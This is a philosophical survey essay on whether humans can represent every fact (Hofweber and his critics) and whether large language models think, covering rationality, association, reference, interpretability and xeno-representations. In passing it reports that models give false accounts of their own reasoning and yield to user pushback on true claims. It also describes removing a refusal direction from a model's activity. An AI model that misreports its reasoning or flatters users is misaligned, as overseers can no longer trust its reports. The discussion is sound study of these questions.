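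Most of reality might be impossible for us to think about, and we might not notice. If we can think of an event, we can usually think of its cause, and if we can think of a fact, we can usually think of what explains it. So our questions would keep leading us to things we can think about. This would not matter to someone who wants to know who ate her apple, but it would matter a great deal to a philosopher who claims that everything is physical, since the claim might seem obvious to her only because of what she can think about.

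### What "everything" covers

Having made this case, Hofweber argues that it depends on a mistaken assumption. We tend to picture facts as a collection of things that are simply there, some within our reach and others perhaps not. He thinks this picture comes from misunderstanding clauses that begin with "that". In "Ann believes that grass is green", the words "that grass is green" appear to refer to something, as "Ann" does. Hofweber holds that they specify what Ann believes without referring to anything.

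It seems to follow that Ann believes *something*, which sounds as though there must be an object after all. Hofweber answers that "something" and "everything" have two uses. Sometimes they are about the things that exist, and sometimes they only let us generalise over sentences in our own language. If a girl wants a unicorn, she wants something, although there are no unicorns. On this second use, "she wants something" amounts to a very long statement, "she wants a unicorn, or she wants a pony, or...", with one part for every way our language can complete "she wants...". "Everything" works the same way, but joins the parts with "and".

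| Sentence | If it is about the things that exist | If it generalises over our sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Everything exists | True, since whatever there is exists | False, since it implies that Santa Claus exists |
| Everything that could be so can be thought by us | Doubtful, for the reasons given above | "We can think that grass is green, and we can think that snow is black, and..." |

If "that" clauses do not refer to objects, then talk about every fact must be of the second kind. The last entry in the table is then true, because each of its parts contains an English sentence and we can think what English sentences express. So no fact is ineffable for us. This includes facts about real numbers, because Hofweber allows the sentences to contain blanks that any object can fill, so "*x* is a real number" covers all the facts of that form at once.

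Hofweber argues that aliens, too, could not represent more facts than we can, because we can already represent all of them. They might still have better spaceships and easily conquer the Earth. On his view, if they wrote something that nobody could translate even in principle, it would have no content. They might claim to have something better than truth, which we could call truth\*. Hofweber replies that truth\* is not truth, so we would not be missing any truths by lacking it. Davidson reached a similar conclusion about untranslatable languages, but from a theory of how words get their meaning.

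Writing for the blog Page 99 Test (2023), Hofweber uses "harmony" for the condition that human thought or language can represent every fact. He means human minds in particular, not just minds in general. He insists that the claim is not a trick, as it would be if a man claimed to own everything and meant only his own belongings. Hofweber believes that when we talk about facts, "every" in its ordinary, unrestricted sense generalises over our sentences. He also denies that we make things true. Electrons would be just as they are if we had never existed. According to the summary of his book *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), human minds constrain the totality of facts without constructing it, while the totality of things is independent of us.

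### Objections to Hofweber

Trueman (2020), in *Idealism and the Identity Theory of Truth*, agrees with Hofweber that "that" clauses do not refer to objects but denies that the rest of Hofweber's view follows. He points out that we can generalise about facts by talking about how things are, rather than by talking about objects or summing up our own sentences. "There is something Ann and Ben both believe" then means that there is a way for the world to be such that Ann and Ben both believe the world is that way. Trueman stresses that a way for the world to be is what we express with a whole sentence, not a special kind of object. On this reading, the claim that some facts are ineffable means that there is a way for the world to be such that we cannot think the world is that way, and nothing about English guarantees that this claim is false.

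Hofweber has objected to this kind of reading elsewhere. "Something is annoying Simon" seems to follow both from "Daniel is annoying Simon" and from "That he hasn't eaten yet is annoying Simon", but on Trueman's account "something" would have to mean different things in the two cases. Trueman replies that Hofweber has the same difficulty. If "that he hasn't eaten yet" refers to nothing, then "is annoying Simon" cannot describe an object there, as it does in the sentence about Daniel. The phrase must therefore function differently in the two sentences, however we read "something".

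Trueman also argues that Hofweber's reading gives the wrong answer in a more familiar case. Nobody could have stated quantum mechanics in the languages of a thousand years ago, which could not express the concept of a lepton, a type of particle such as the electron. In another thousand years there will probably be theories that present-day English cannot express. So it seems true that some fact cannot be expressed in present-day English. But Hofweber's reading treats this claim as a summary of sentences in present-day English, so it means "present-day English cannot express that grass is green, or it cannot express that snow is white, or...", and every part of that is false.

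The nine-year-olds raise a similar problem for Hofweber's argument. Suppose again that they are the only people, and that their language has no words for anything beyond their understanding. Their philosopher could use Hofweber's reasoning to argue that no creature could represent more facts than they can. If we landed on their planet, he could tell us that our theory of gravity was about facts\*, not further facts. He would be wrong, and it is hard to see why the same argument would be any better when we make it.

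Hofweber might reply that people with no word for leptons could borrow one. He already lets us borrow names for objects, and he leaves open whether we may also borrow words for properties. He says an alien word might be enough to represent something "even if it isn't enough for understanding". If so, people a thousand years ago could have represented facts about leptons once a visitor gave them the word, and the nine-year-olds could represent the curvature of space-time. But then it is no longer surprising that we can represent every fact, and higher beings could still understand many things that we never would. If Hofweber does not allow such borrowing, he has no obvious answer to Trueman's example.

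Hofweber also says that whether "that" clauses refer is a largely empirical question about how people use language. It would be remarkable if research on English grammar could show that no alien will ever know a fact that we cannot think. Matti Eklund (2025), in a review of *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, notes that Hofweber defends idealism "primarily on the basis of a linguistic argument" and spends much of the book defending the legitimacy of his strategy. Eklund's own book, *Alien Structure* (2024), is about languages whose structure differs from that of any human language. Mahant (2025), in a review of *Alien Structure*, distinguishes the unfamiliar, which we could come to know by examining it, from the alien, which our concepts and language cannot describe at all. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, Eklund remarks that finding out how every human language works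 would not be enough to know how language works in general.

This remark doesn't refute Hofweber, who can say that he was asked a question in a human language and answered it by explaining what the words mean. But perhaps the question should not be about facts. In a dissertation that Hofweber supervised, Krasimira Filcheva argues that the idea that some aspects of reality are ineffable for humans should not be stated in terms of ineffable facts or truths (*The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, 2017). If she is right, Hofweber could be right about the word "fact" and we might still be missing some aspect of reality.

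### Whether higher beings would be intelligible to us

McDowell tied the idea of a thinker to mutual intelligibility. Mutual intelligibility can only require that two thinkers be able to understand some of each other's thoughts. If they had to be able to understand all of them, a physicist and a nine-year-old could not both be thinkers, which is absurd. They understand each other perfectly well about everyday things such as breakfast and buses.

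A higher being would easily pass this test if it were superior to us only as the chess players are to the child. Anyone who can see a mate in four can see a mate in one, which the child can see too. A being that could hold very long thoughts in mind could presumably think their parts separately, and we could follow many of the shorter parts if they were built from concepts we share. The being would seem to us like a person who talks sense about ordinary things and sometimes says things too complicated for us to take in.

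If its basic concepts were different from ours, we could not count on this. But Nagel's higher beings also understand what we think. To understand someone who believes that the lake is frozen, a being has to be able to think of the lake as frozen, and we can follow that thought. Understanding therefore can't be entirely one-way. Any being that understands our thoughts shares at least those thoughts with us, and if it were willing to talk, we could discuss the lake. We would then have some reason to believe it if it said it also knew things we could never grasp, just as we had reason to believe the Saturnian's report on the Plutonian's conversation.

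If a being had concepts entirely unlike ours and could not understand us either, it might be far more intelligent than we are, but we could not tell this from its conversation. Nagel's comparison with the nine-year-olds would not help, because we have a great deal in common with nine-year-olds.

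## Large language models that speak our languages

The visitor from space spoke, or seemed to, but nobody could tell what its words meant. If you tell a chatbot that gulls keep stealing your sandwiches, it may answer that gulls remember where they have found food. Anyone who reads English will understand that answer, but we can doubt whether there is anyone who means it, in the sense of believing that gulls remember such things.

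The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, a network of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In the first, the network receives trillions of words of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "To be or not to", it should give "be" a high probability. An algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. After this stage, the network can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. In the second stage, developers train it on examples of good replies and then on people's rankings of its own replies. By autumn 2026, the leading systems also wrote out long reasoning before answering, took in images, and used tools such as search engines and programs that run code.

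### The argument from rationality

In *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* (2024), Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that such models have no thoughts at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument like this:

1. If large language models think, they are rational.
2. If large language models think, they are not rational.
3. So large language models do not think.

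Both premises can be true if the models don't think, though they may seem to contradict each other. "Rational" here means making correct inferences in most cases. An inference is correct if the beliefs someone starts from entail the conclusion or make it more likely.

Stoljar and Zhang's first premise is a generalisation that allows for ordinary human lapses. They say that if an individual's beliefs never supported each other, it would be better to suppose that it isn't a thinker than that it is a hopelessly irrational one. Davidson's interpreter reasoned similarly when she looked for a mostly consistent speaker.

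The second premise concerns what the models' own premises would be about, and doesn't depend on their wrong answers. Stoljar and Zhang take those premises to be about statistical patterns among words. Suppose a model concludes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Its premise would be that "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is". The model would be confusing a word with a city, like someone who thinks that Canberra has eight letters because its name does. If the conclusion is also about words, the inference may be correct, but the model is thinking only about words.

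This would not obviously be a confusion. "Canberra" follows those words so often because many of the people who wrote them knew what the capital was. A historian who finds a flood mentioned in a hundred letters also rightly draws a conclusion about the world from words. She assumes that people who write about floods are mostly truthful, a premise a model might lack. But a ten-year-old who believes her atlas may never have considered whether atlases are accurate.

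It is also doubtful that training a system on words limits it to beliefs about words. A person's eyes receive only light, yet she sees a red cube without inferring its presence from beliefs about light. Whether a network trained on text could likewise come to represent things other than text depends on what happens inside it.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They point out that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a step in a pupil's proof as wrong does not conclude that the pupil inferred nothing. They argue that this holds on three different theories of inference. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer is to take your premises to support your conclusion, which you can do even when they don't. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that an inference follows a formal rule built into the mind, and the rule may be a bad one. Cameron Buckner's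 theory covers lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness that misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked in the head has still made an inference. Since inferring is a way of thinking, Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that if the models are irrational, they think.

Stoljar and Zhang could accept that conclusion. They hold that the models make no inferences at all. If so, the models are no more irrational than a thermostat. To refute the first premise, one would have to show that something could make inferences that were mostly or always wrong, and this doesn't follow from the fact that each bad inference is an inference. A bad chess move is still a move, but someone who pushes the pieces around with no regard for the rules isn't playing chess at all. The premise seems right if it means that a thinker must get some inferences right, but it is much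 less secure if it means most of them, since a person with a delusion might get most inferences wrong for weeks and still be a thinker.

### Riddles, spelling and proofs

Other sceptics point to wrong answers. Models became notorious for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". They also did badly on altered versions of an old riddle. In the original, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on the man's son says, "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models still gave this answer to versions in which the mother had died.

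In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call the sceptic's argument from these cases the robustness strategy. The sceptic reasons that a system with a certain ability should succeed on every task that needs only that ability, so a failure suggests that its earlier successes had some other cause. They accept that such failures can be good evidence but think people draw the conclusion too quickly. A model may receive "strawberry" as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so its trouble with the letters is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The riddle resembles a trick question that fools people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason.

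Such examples also go out of date. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute the Moses mistake to early or smaller models, and the reports they cite about the riddle are from 2024 and 2025. A system that writes out its steps can spell "strawberry" one letter at a time before counting. Even if a system of late 2026 still fails at some of these puzzles, it would be a mistake to describe it by a list of failures from 2024.

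There is also better evidence on the other side. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of advanced mathematics. Some AI systems also write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. When a proof passes this check, its conclusion follows from its premises, whatever we think of the system that produced it. So it is hard to deny that what such a system starts from sometimes supports what it concludes.

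The evidence has limits. As Millière and Buckner warn, a model may do well on a test because its training data contained similar problems. Even with a formal proof, a mathematician has to judge whether the computer checked the statement she wanted to prove. If a system proposes many steps and a checker rejects the bad ones, the result is partly due to the checker. And correct inference can't be sufficient for thinking, since the proof checker Lean never accepts an invalid step and nobody supposes that Lean thinks.

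Stoljar and Zhang could also reply that one can check a formal proof by manipulating symbols according to rules, without considering what the symbols stand for. They already allowed that a model might make correct inferences about tokens, so they could accept all the proofs and still deny that the model has thoughts about numbers, let alone about gulls. The proofs therefore show that models can reason correctly, but not that they reason about anything other than words.

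### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if models think at all, they probably think only by association rather than by reasoning. Someone who once vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at its smell ever after. Learning that somebody had poisoned that helping would not cure them, because the aversion is an association, not a conclusion that the new information could undermine.

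Further experience does weaken an association. In extinction, one thing keeps occurring without the other, as when a bell rings day after day and no food follows. In counterconditioning, something acquires the opposite value, as when a dog gets a shock each time it tries to leave the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues propose a test based on this: a step from one mental state to another is probably associative if these two methods can directly change it and reasons cannot. They apply the test to the ways people can change what a trained model does.

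| Way of changing the model | Example | Verdict of Gottlieb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More training on text | A model that always follows "sleep" with "furiously" meets so many other sentences that it switches to "peacefully" | Extinction |
| Training on people's ratings | Low scores put an end to replies such as "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Adjusting how random the output is | "France" becomes "France, which is in Europe" | Not a direct change; more like an electrode in the brain |
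| Conversation | A user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a way of giving the model reasons |

The argument depends on the last row, since conversation is how we give one another reasons. If a model is told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and is then asked what goes with 4, it will answer 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this does not look like association. But they argue that any lasting beliefs a model has must be in its weights, which a conversation leaves unchanged, so nothing a user tells it can become one of its beliefs. They also hold that a consideration can be someone's own reason only if she believes it. They consider whether a conversation might rationally redirect the model's attention. They reply that attention is rational only when a conclusion guides it, so we would first have to know that the model draws conclusions.

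This argument is ingenious, but it counts only beliefs that last. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, places standing beliefs in the weights and active judgements in the network's momentary activity, which changes with every word of a conversation. If a stranger tells me that the bridge is closed, she gives me a reason to turn the car round, even if I have forgotten her by the evening. People with severe amnesia can follow an argument whose conclusion they will not remember. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, so they need some other ground for denying that such judgements can be reasons.

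A purely associative mind would not clearly be a thinker either, in the sense of a subject that can hold things to be so. As they note, someone can associate lawyers with being unscrupulous without judging that lawyers are unscrupulous. In a purely associative mind, one state would bring on another, but nothing would be a reason for or against anything. We can still call association "thinking", as in "that made me think of lawyers", but thinking of lawyers in this sense is far from having a view about them.

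### One world or two

A 2025 exchange also addresses the charge that models deal only in words. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi accepts that a model does not refer to the world outside it, but denies that its language is therefore fake. She takes from Kant the idea that a mind orders separate items into a unified whole, and argues that a model does this too, though without a self, building up "not the world as such but a world". It can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", for instance, without any memory of summers by the Mediterranean.

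Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies that this inner world is the kind of conceptual scheme Davidson argued against. We would have evidence of a separate world only if translation broke down, and models translate well. He argues that when a chatbot cites a book that does not exist, we can call this a mistake only because we take most of its sentences to be about the same things we talk about. On his account, people with bodies and senses connect the model with those things, because they wrote the text it learned from.

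Fazi answers that the invented book is a mistake only for us. On her view, the model has produced a probable continuation, as it always does, and for the model the output is true as long as it coheres with the rest of what the model represents. She says that people and machines exchange text, but not necessarily its meaning. She counts three worlds, one human, one machine and one shared. Aliens who landed on Earth would also approach us from a world of their own. She denies being a relativist, since she thinks the worlds can be compared, though with difficulty.

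Denson gets less help from Davidson than he hopes. Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences a speaker holds true, whereas Denson thinks we interpret a model's output without supposing that the model believes anything. If he is right, the model's sentences are about our world because of what the original writers believed, and the model may not be a thinker. His argument therefore supports the claim that the words are about our gulls, but not the claim that the model has thoughts about gulls.

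A more serious difficulty for Fazi's position is that if a model's output is true whenever it coheres with the model's own representations, nothing outside the model can make it false. McDowell objected to Davidson on the same grounds, that thinking would be constrained only by its own consistency. It is unclear what makes such a structure of representations a world that the model represents, rather than just a structure.

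Some mistakes also seem to belong to the model, not just to its readers. Millière and Buckner explain how researchers could find one. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a network has to choose between "is" and "are". Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from the network's activity whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose the network chooses "is", the probe detects "singular", and changing only that part of the activity to "plural" makes the network choose "are". This would be good evidence that the network had misrepresented the subject, because that error would explain the wrong verb.

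Singular and plural are still features of words, and it is harder to say what could make a state of the network right or wrong about gulls. Many philosophers hold that a state represents something if a process of selection has given it the function of carrying information about that thing, as evolution gave frogs a state for detecting flies. Predicting text seems to select only for information about text. But Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that the later stages of training, especially training on people's preferences, can select for information about the world. If people mark down answers that mention invented books, inventing one is a failure by the standard that shaped the model. That standard came from outside the model, just as the frog's came from outside the frog. Tools provide another check, because a program the model wrote may crash however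 well it coheres with everything else.

### Borrowed words

Denson's suggestion that words keep their connection with the world as they pass through a model has support in the philosophy of language. Saul Kripke argued that people can use a name successfully while knowing almost nothing about its bearer. A pupil who thinks Aristotle was a Roman general is wrong, but her belief is still about Aristotle, because she got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words could refer in the same way, as long as the model counts as a member of the community that uses them.

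Putnam imagined an ant whose tracks in the sand happen to look like Winston Churchill. The tracks do not depict Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. A language model is connected to him through what people have written about him. But Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. According to Millière and Buckner, some philosophers think that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build it to keep using words as people have used them, while others drop the requirement.

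Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald propose that models are a cultural technology whose output inherits its meaning from the texts people wrote. A photocopy of a letter about your aunt is about your aunt, although the photocopier means nothing by it. Lederman and Mahowald also found a problem for their view, which is that a model can draw a picture out of typed characters and label the parts with names nobody has used for them before. The model can't have inherited the reference of those names. To explain such cases, they suggest that we may credit a model with beliefs and intentions if that gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour.

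These new names matter, even though they are trivial. A model's words could inherit their reference to things in the world without the model thinking, so inherited reference can't help us decide whether the model is a thinker. To decide that, we need to find something it does that copying doesn't explain.

### Interpreting a machine

The principle of charity, which guided the interpreter at the lake, is too easy to apply to a chatbot. The interpreter learned something by finding a reading on which the visitor was mostly right. But a model trained on human writing will produce sentences we agree with whether or not it believes them, so we learn little from agreement alone.

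Chalmers proposes using other evidence. He starts from David Lewis's 1974 version of radical interpretation, in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Nobody knows a human being that thoroughly, but engineers have almost complete information about a network's weights, activity and history, and can rerun it under different conditions. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to work out what a system believes and wants from facts like these and facts about its surroundings.

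He would like researchers to build a system that keeps a "thought log". For a game of chess, the log might record that the machine aims to win, judges with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and therefore aims to make that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because *kill* and *humans* appear in both the goal of killing humans and the goal of not killing them. The log must also distinguish between attitudes, because believing that there has been an earthquake is very different from wanting one, or from supposing that there has been one to see what would follow.

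Chalmers draws on two ideas about what makes an internal state represent something, one based on what normally causes the state and the other on what the state goes on to do. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested both with a network they had trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Using a probe, they could identify from the network's activity which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activity for one square from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white tile there. The state seems to have carried information about the square and guided play. This is some evidence that a network trained on moves can also represent the board.

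Other methods show how such attributions can go wrong. Kevin Meng and colleagues located activity in a network that seemed to matter for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and altered the network so that it put the tower in Rome. The network then produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not continue the words "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The first result looks like a change of belief, but anyone who believed that the tower was in Rome could do both. The change was too tied to one form of words to be a belief, and it would do poorly by Evans's standard that a thinker can use the parts of a thought in other thoughts.

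To train a probe, researchers have to know whether the proposition is true, which is easy with Othello but hard with most of what people talk about. A probe may also pick up a correlation that the network never uses. The reasoning a model writes before answering is already in English, but it may be an unreliable guide to the model's attitudes. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave false accounts of why they had reached an answer.

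Even a complete log would not show that the machine was a thinker. Chalmers deliberately allows "generalized" attitudes that need no mind, so that researchers can work without first settling what a mind is. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of 70. For the question of thinking, the most useful part would be an extension he calls reason logging, which would record when one attitude supports another. Researchers could then repeat the Ngamba experiment with the stone and the leaf, and look inside the model for evidence that nobody could look for inside the chimpanzees. If a model judges that the lake is frozen because of a weather report, and then learns that the report is ten years old, the log should show whether its confidence falls *because* it has lost that support.

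### "It only predicts the next word"

Some people would reject such evidence in advance because they think a model only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the etiological strategy because it relies on the causes of a model's behaviour. Some versions claim that these causes explain the behaviour without any need to mention thinking, while others claim that they rule thinking out.

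Attributing thought to a language model is superfluous only if explanations of its behaviour that mention thought compete with those that don't, and the latter are better. Often they don't compete. When a woman takes her umbrella, a neuroscientist may be able to explain her movements by the firing of neurons, but this doesn't show that she had no belief about rain. Someone who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out belief must either say the same of neurons or explain the difference.

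Being trained to predict text doesn't rule out thinking, either. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to make a simple inference. Texts contain many such inferences, so a network might become good at predicting text partly by learning to reason. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for treating what a system was trained to do as a full description of what it does. Developers also train chatbots to do more than predict text.

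Where the explanations do compete, the sceptic usually says that hers is simpler. But simplicity only decides between explanations that are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues point out that "it predicts the next token" is compatible with any output. We can't use it to predict which problems a model will solve. The hypothesis that a model can keep track of what other people believe does imply that the model will succeed at certain new tasks, so we can test it.

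In a 2021 paper that popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots", Emily Bender and colleagues made the stronger claim that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This was truer of the models of 2021 than of later ones, which developers also train on how people rate their replies. Earning a high rating is not the same as sharing a thought, but because this training involves some exchange with people, a critic now has to say what that exchange lacks.

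Debunking works better against a model's reports of its own feelings. If a model writes that it feels lonely, Grzankowski and colleagues accept that its training on human descriptions of loneliness plausibly explains the sentence without assuming that the model is lonely. They conclude that everyday practice gives us some reason to credit models with undemanding states such as knowledge, belief and desire, though further evidence could defeat that reason. They think we should be more careful about crediting models with conscious experience.

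Training does not explain away the signs of belief in the same way, partly because a model can copy a description of loneliness without being lonely, but it can't solve a new problem just by copying. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that held intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous table, but Millière and Buckner note that real models memorise some text and also produce a great deal that is not in their training data. So we should give little weight to a model's claim that it believes something, and more to what it can do with the information in situations nobody has written about.

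### Life, practice and accountability

A model might pass all these tests and still be the wrong kind of thing to be a thinker. On Haddock's reading of McDowell, a thinker has to be alive. A model does not eat, grow or die, so on this view it could not be a thinker, however well it reasoned. It has had something like an upbringing, since it learned from inherited human writing what people treat as a reason for what. But McDowell said that a dog can also acquire a second nature through training without entering the space of reasons, so the model's training can't show that it is a thinker.

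Digestion and growth seem irrelevant to whether having a fever is a reason to doubt that the room is hot. But a life does supply a single subject. If one person believes that the lake is frozen and another believes that it is not, neither has contradicted herself. Beliefs conflict in a way that requires someone to change her mind only when the same thinker holds them. Thinking of any kind requires a single subject, and humans happen to meet this requirement by being continuous living creatures.

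Models may have trouble meeting this requirement. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that "the model" could be the underlying network or any of its many running copies. One copy may be telling a user that the lake is frozen while another tells someone else that it is not. If the network is the subject, it constantly contradicts itself without detecting it. It seems better to look for a subject within a single conversation, where earlier remarks can count against later ones and the system can withdraw something it said. Such a subject might last only an afternoon, which would be strange but not incoherent for a thinker.

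In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) draws on Wittgenstein and Brandom to raise a different objection. People decide whether a chatbot's output is correct, bear responsibility for it and determine what happens to it. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, a person detects the error and a doctor or company has to answer for it. On this view, committing oneself to a claim means having a place among others who can challenge it, impose sanctions and withdraw their trust. Because this is a position and not an ability, he writes, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." Greater capability alone would not give a model that position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could.

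This is a convincing account of who is responsible for the wrong dose. It would be less convincing as an account of who can think, and Fenoglio himself treats the question of understanding as secondary. Courts once refused to hear the testimony of enslaved people, who knew what they had seen. Fenoglio could reply that enslaved people held one another to account. But a castaway with nobody to challenge or punish her can still believe that it is going to rain. He could answer that she learned to think among other people, but then what matters is how she learned, and a model that learned from people's writing and corrections is not obviously excluded.

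The appeal to shared practices can also be read in two ways, since sharing a practice could mean agreeing on how to go on or having the needs and feelings from which the practice grew. Models already share many of our practices in the first sense. Asked to keep adding 2 after 1000, a model writes 1002, as we do, and it uses a vast range of other words as we would. Models don't have the needs and feelings, and this may well limit how far they can understand a rebuke or a joke. But a being can add without a sense of humour, so these needs and feelings are part of how humans think rather than a requirement for thinking.

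Accountability does involve an ability that any thinker needs. Someone who believes the lake is frozen must be able to treat some things as evidence that it is not, even if nobody else is there to point them out. A chatbot that gives up true claims as readily as false ones whenever a user objects is responding to the objection and not to the reason for it, even if its apologies make it seem to have this ability. An experimenter could test for this by always objecting in the same confident tone and varying only whether the objection is sound.

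## Distinctions inside a machine that match no human concept

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., September 2026) proposes that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. It calls such a distinction a xeno-representation, from the Greek word for a stranger. When we ask whether a chatbot believes that gulls remember where they found food, we know what the belief would be, but we might not know what some of the model's other internal states represent.

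A xeno-representation would be hard to understand in itself. Great ability or strange behaviour is not enough. A system might outperform us at everything, pursue odd goals, or suggest research that no human would have thought of, and we could still understand all of this once somebody explained it.

Pierucci and colleagues state the idea with sets. M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses. H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own, such as a plural subject or a refusal. X contains the rest of M, written X = M \ H. Human concepts that the model lacks are in none of these sets. The definitions don't settle whether X has any members.

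Researchers who study the inside of neural networks keep finding familiar things, such as truth, sentiment and the names of places. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why so large a universe shows no sign of aliens. They suggest that the familiar findings result from the researchers' methods. To train a probe, for instance, a researcher needs examples already labelled with a human concept. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers usually judge its results by whether they can name what it finds. This explains how they could have missed distinctions that match no human concept, but it gives us no reason to think that such distinctions exist.

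### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more properties of a network's states than there are descriptions. At any point in its calculation, a network is in some state, which we can write as a list of numbers, one for each unit. They count any set of states as a property. For instance, the property of representing a plural subject is the set of states in which the network does so. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether in English, mathematics or computer code.

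Possible descriptions, like English sentences, are countable, meaning that we can put them all in one numbered list. Suppose the network has infinitely many possible states, and we number some of them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each description that picks out a property applies to some of these states and not to others.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Description 1** | in | out | in | in |
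| **Description 2** | out | out | in | out |
| **Description 3** | in | in | in | out |
| **Description 4** | out | in | out | out |
| **New property** | out | in | out | in |

The last row reverses the entries on the diagonal, so the new property differs from the first description's property over state 1, from the second's over state 2, and so on. Since the list contains every description, no description picks out the new property. The mathematician Georg Cantor used this method to prove that any set has more subsets than members.

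Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states. A network of ten units, each either on or off, has 1,024 states. A property either holds or doesn't hold in each state, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties, a number with 309 digits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of at most 100 bits, a number with 31 digits. So almost none of this tiny network's properties have a description that short.

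We can describe each of them in 1,024 bits by going through the states in order and writing 1 for "in" and 0 for "out". So in the finite case, no property is indescribable in principle. But this method soon becomes useless as networks grow. For a thousand such units, the description would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### What the count leaves open

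The mathematics is correct, but it gives almost no reason to believe that X has members. If we choose a property of the ten-unit network by tossing a coin for each state, it will almost certainly have no short description and represent nothing. Ten coins on a table also have 1,024 arrangements and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. So do ten neurons, if we record only whether each is firing, but nobody concludes from this that human brains are full of concepts that humans cannot describe.

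Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties are arbitrary. They hold that a state represents something only if it varies reliably with some regularity and the network uses it. They leave it to experiments to determine whether trained models have representations beyond human concepts.

The argument seems even less relevant than they allow. A distinction belongs to M only if the network uses it, and the network computes whatever it uses with its weights, which fit in a finite file. That file, with a note on where to look, is a finite description of any distinction the network draws, so nothing in M is among the properties that have no finite description. But such a description would be useless for explaining the distinction to anyone, so if X has members, we can describe them and still not understand them.

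In the infinite case, Cantor's method shows that any language with fixed meanings leaves some properties undescribed, but not that every language leaves the same property undescribed. For example, "reverse the diagonal" describes the new property in the table, though in a richer language where we can talk about the list.

Another suggestion is that the geometry of a network's representations gives it distinctions that match no human concept. A network may represent both love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic, as points in a single space with thousands of dimensions. No human has a concept of what lies halfway between them. But any two points have a midpoint, and it may have no significance, like the spot in the sea halfway between London and New York. Pierucci and colleagues agree that a point between love and the theorem is of interest only if the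 network does something systematic with it.

### Locating a distinction without interpreting it

If X has to be found by experiment, researchers need a way to look for something they may not understand. Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers locate a representation by giving its coordinates or a procedure for finding it, and interpret it by saying what distinction it marks. Andy Arditi and colleagues did both when they found a direction in a model's activity connected with refusing requests. The model refused much less when they removed this direction and more when they added it. But researchers could locate a representation without interpreting it, as biologists can recognise a type of sperm-whale coda without knowing whether it means anything.

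A candidate for X should show three signs:

1. Researchers find the same structure again and again across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it has reproducible effects on what the model computes or does.
3. Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable results, although the structure itself stays the same.

One of their imaginary examples is a state that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late step that changes a program's result, and a picture in which the main object turns out to be part of the background. We might label it "overturned expectation". But suppose the state ignored most overturned expectations and responded to cases we would never call that. Suppose too that strengthening it always altered the model's plans in the same way, and that every label people tried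 failed on new cases. The state would then show all three signs.

The second sign needs separate evidence. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Menon and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into simpler components. Some components matched recognisable features of the input but had little effect on what the network did. Experimenters should compare the effect of each change they make to the network with the effect of random changes of the same size, and test it on data they did not use to find the candidate.

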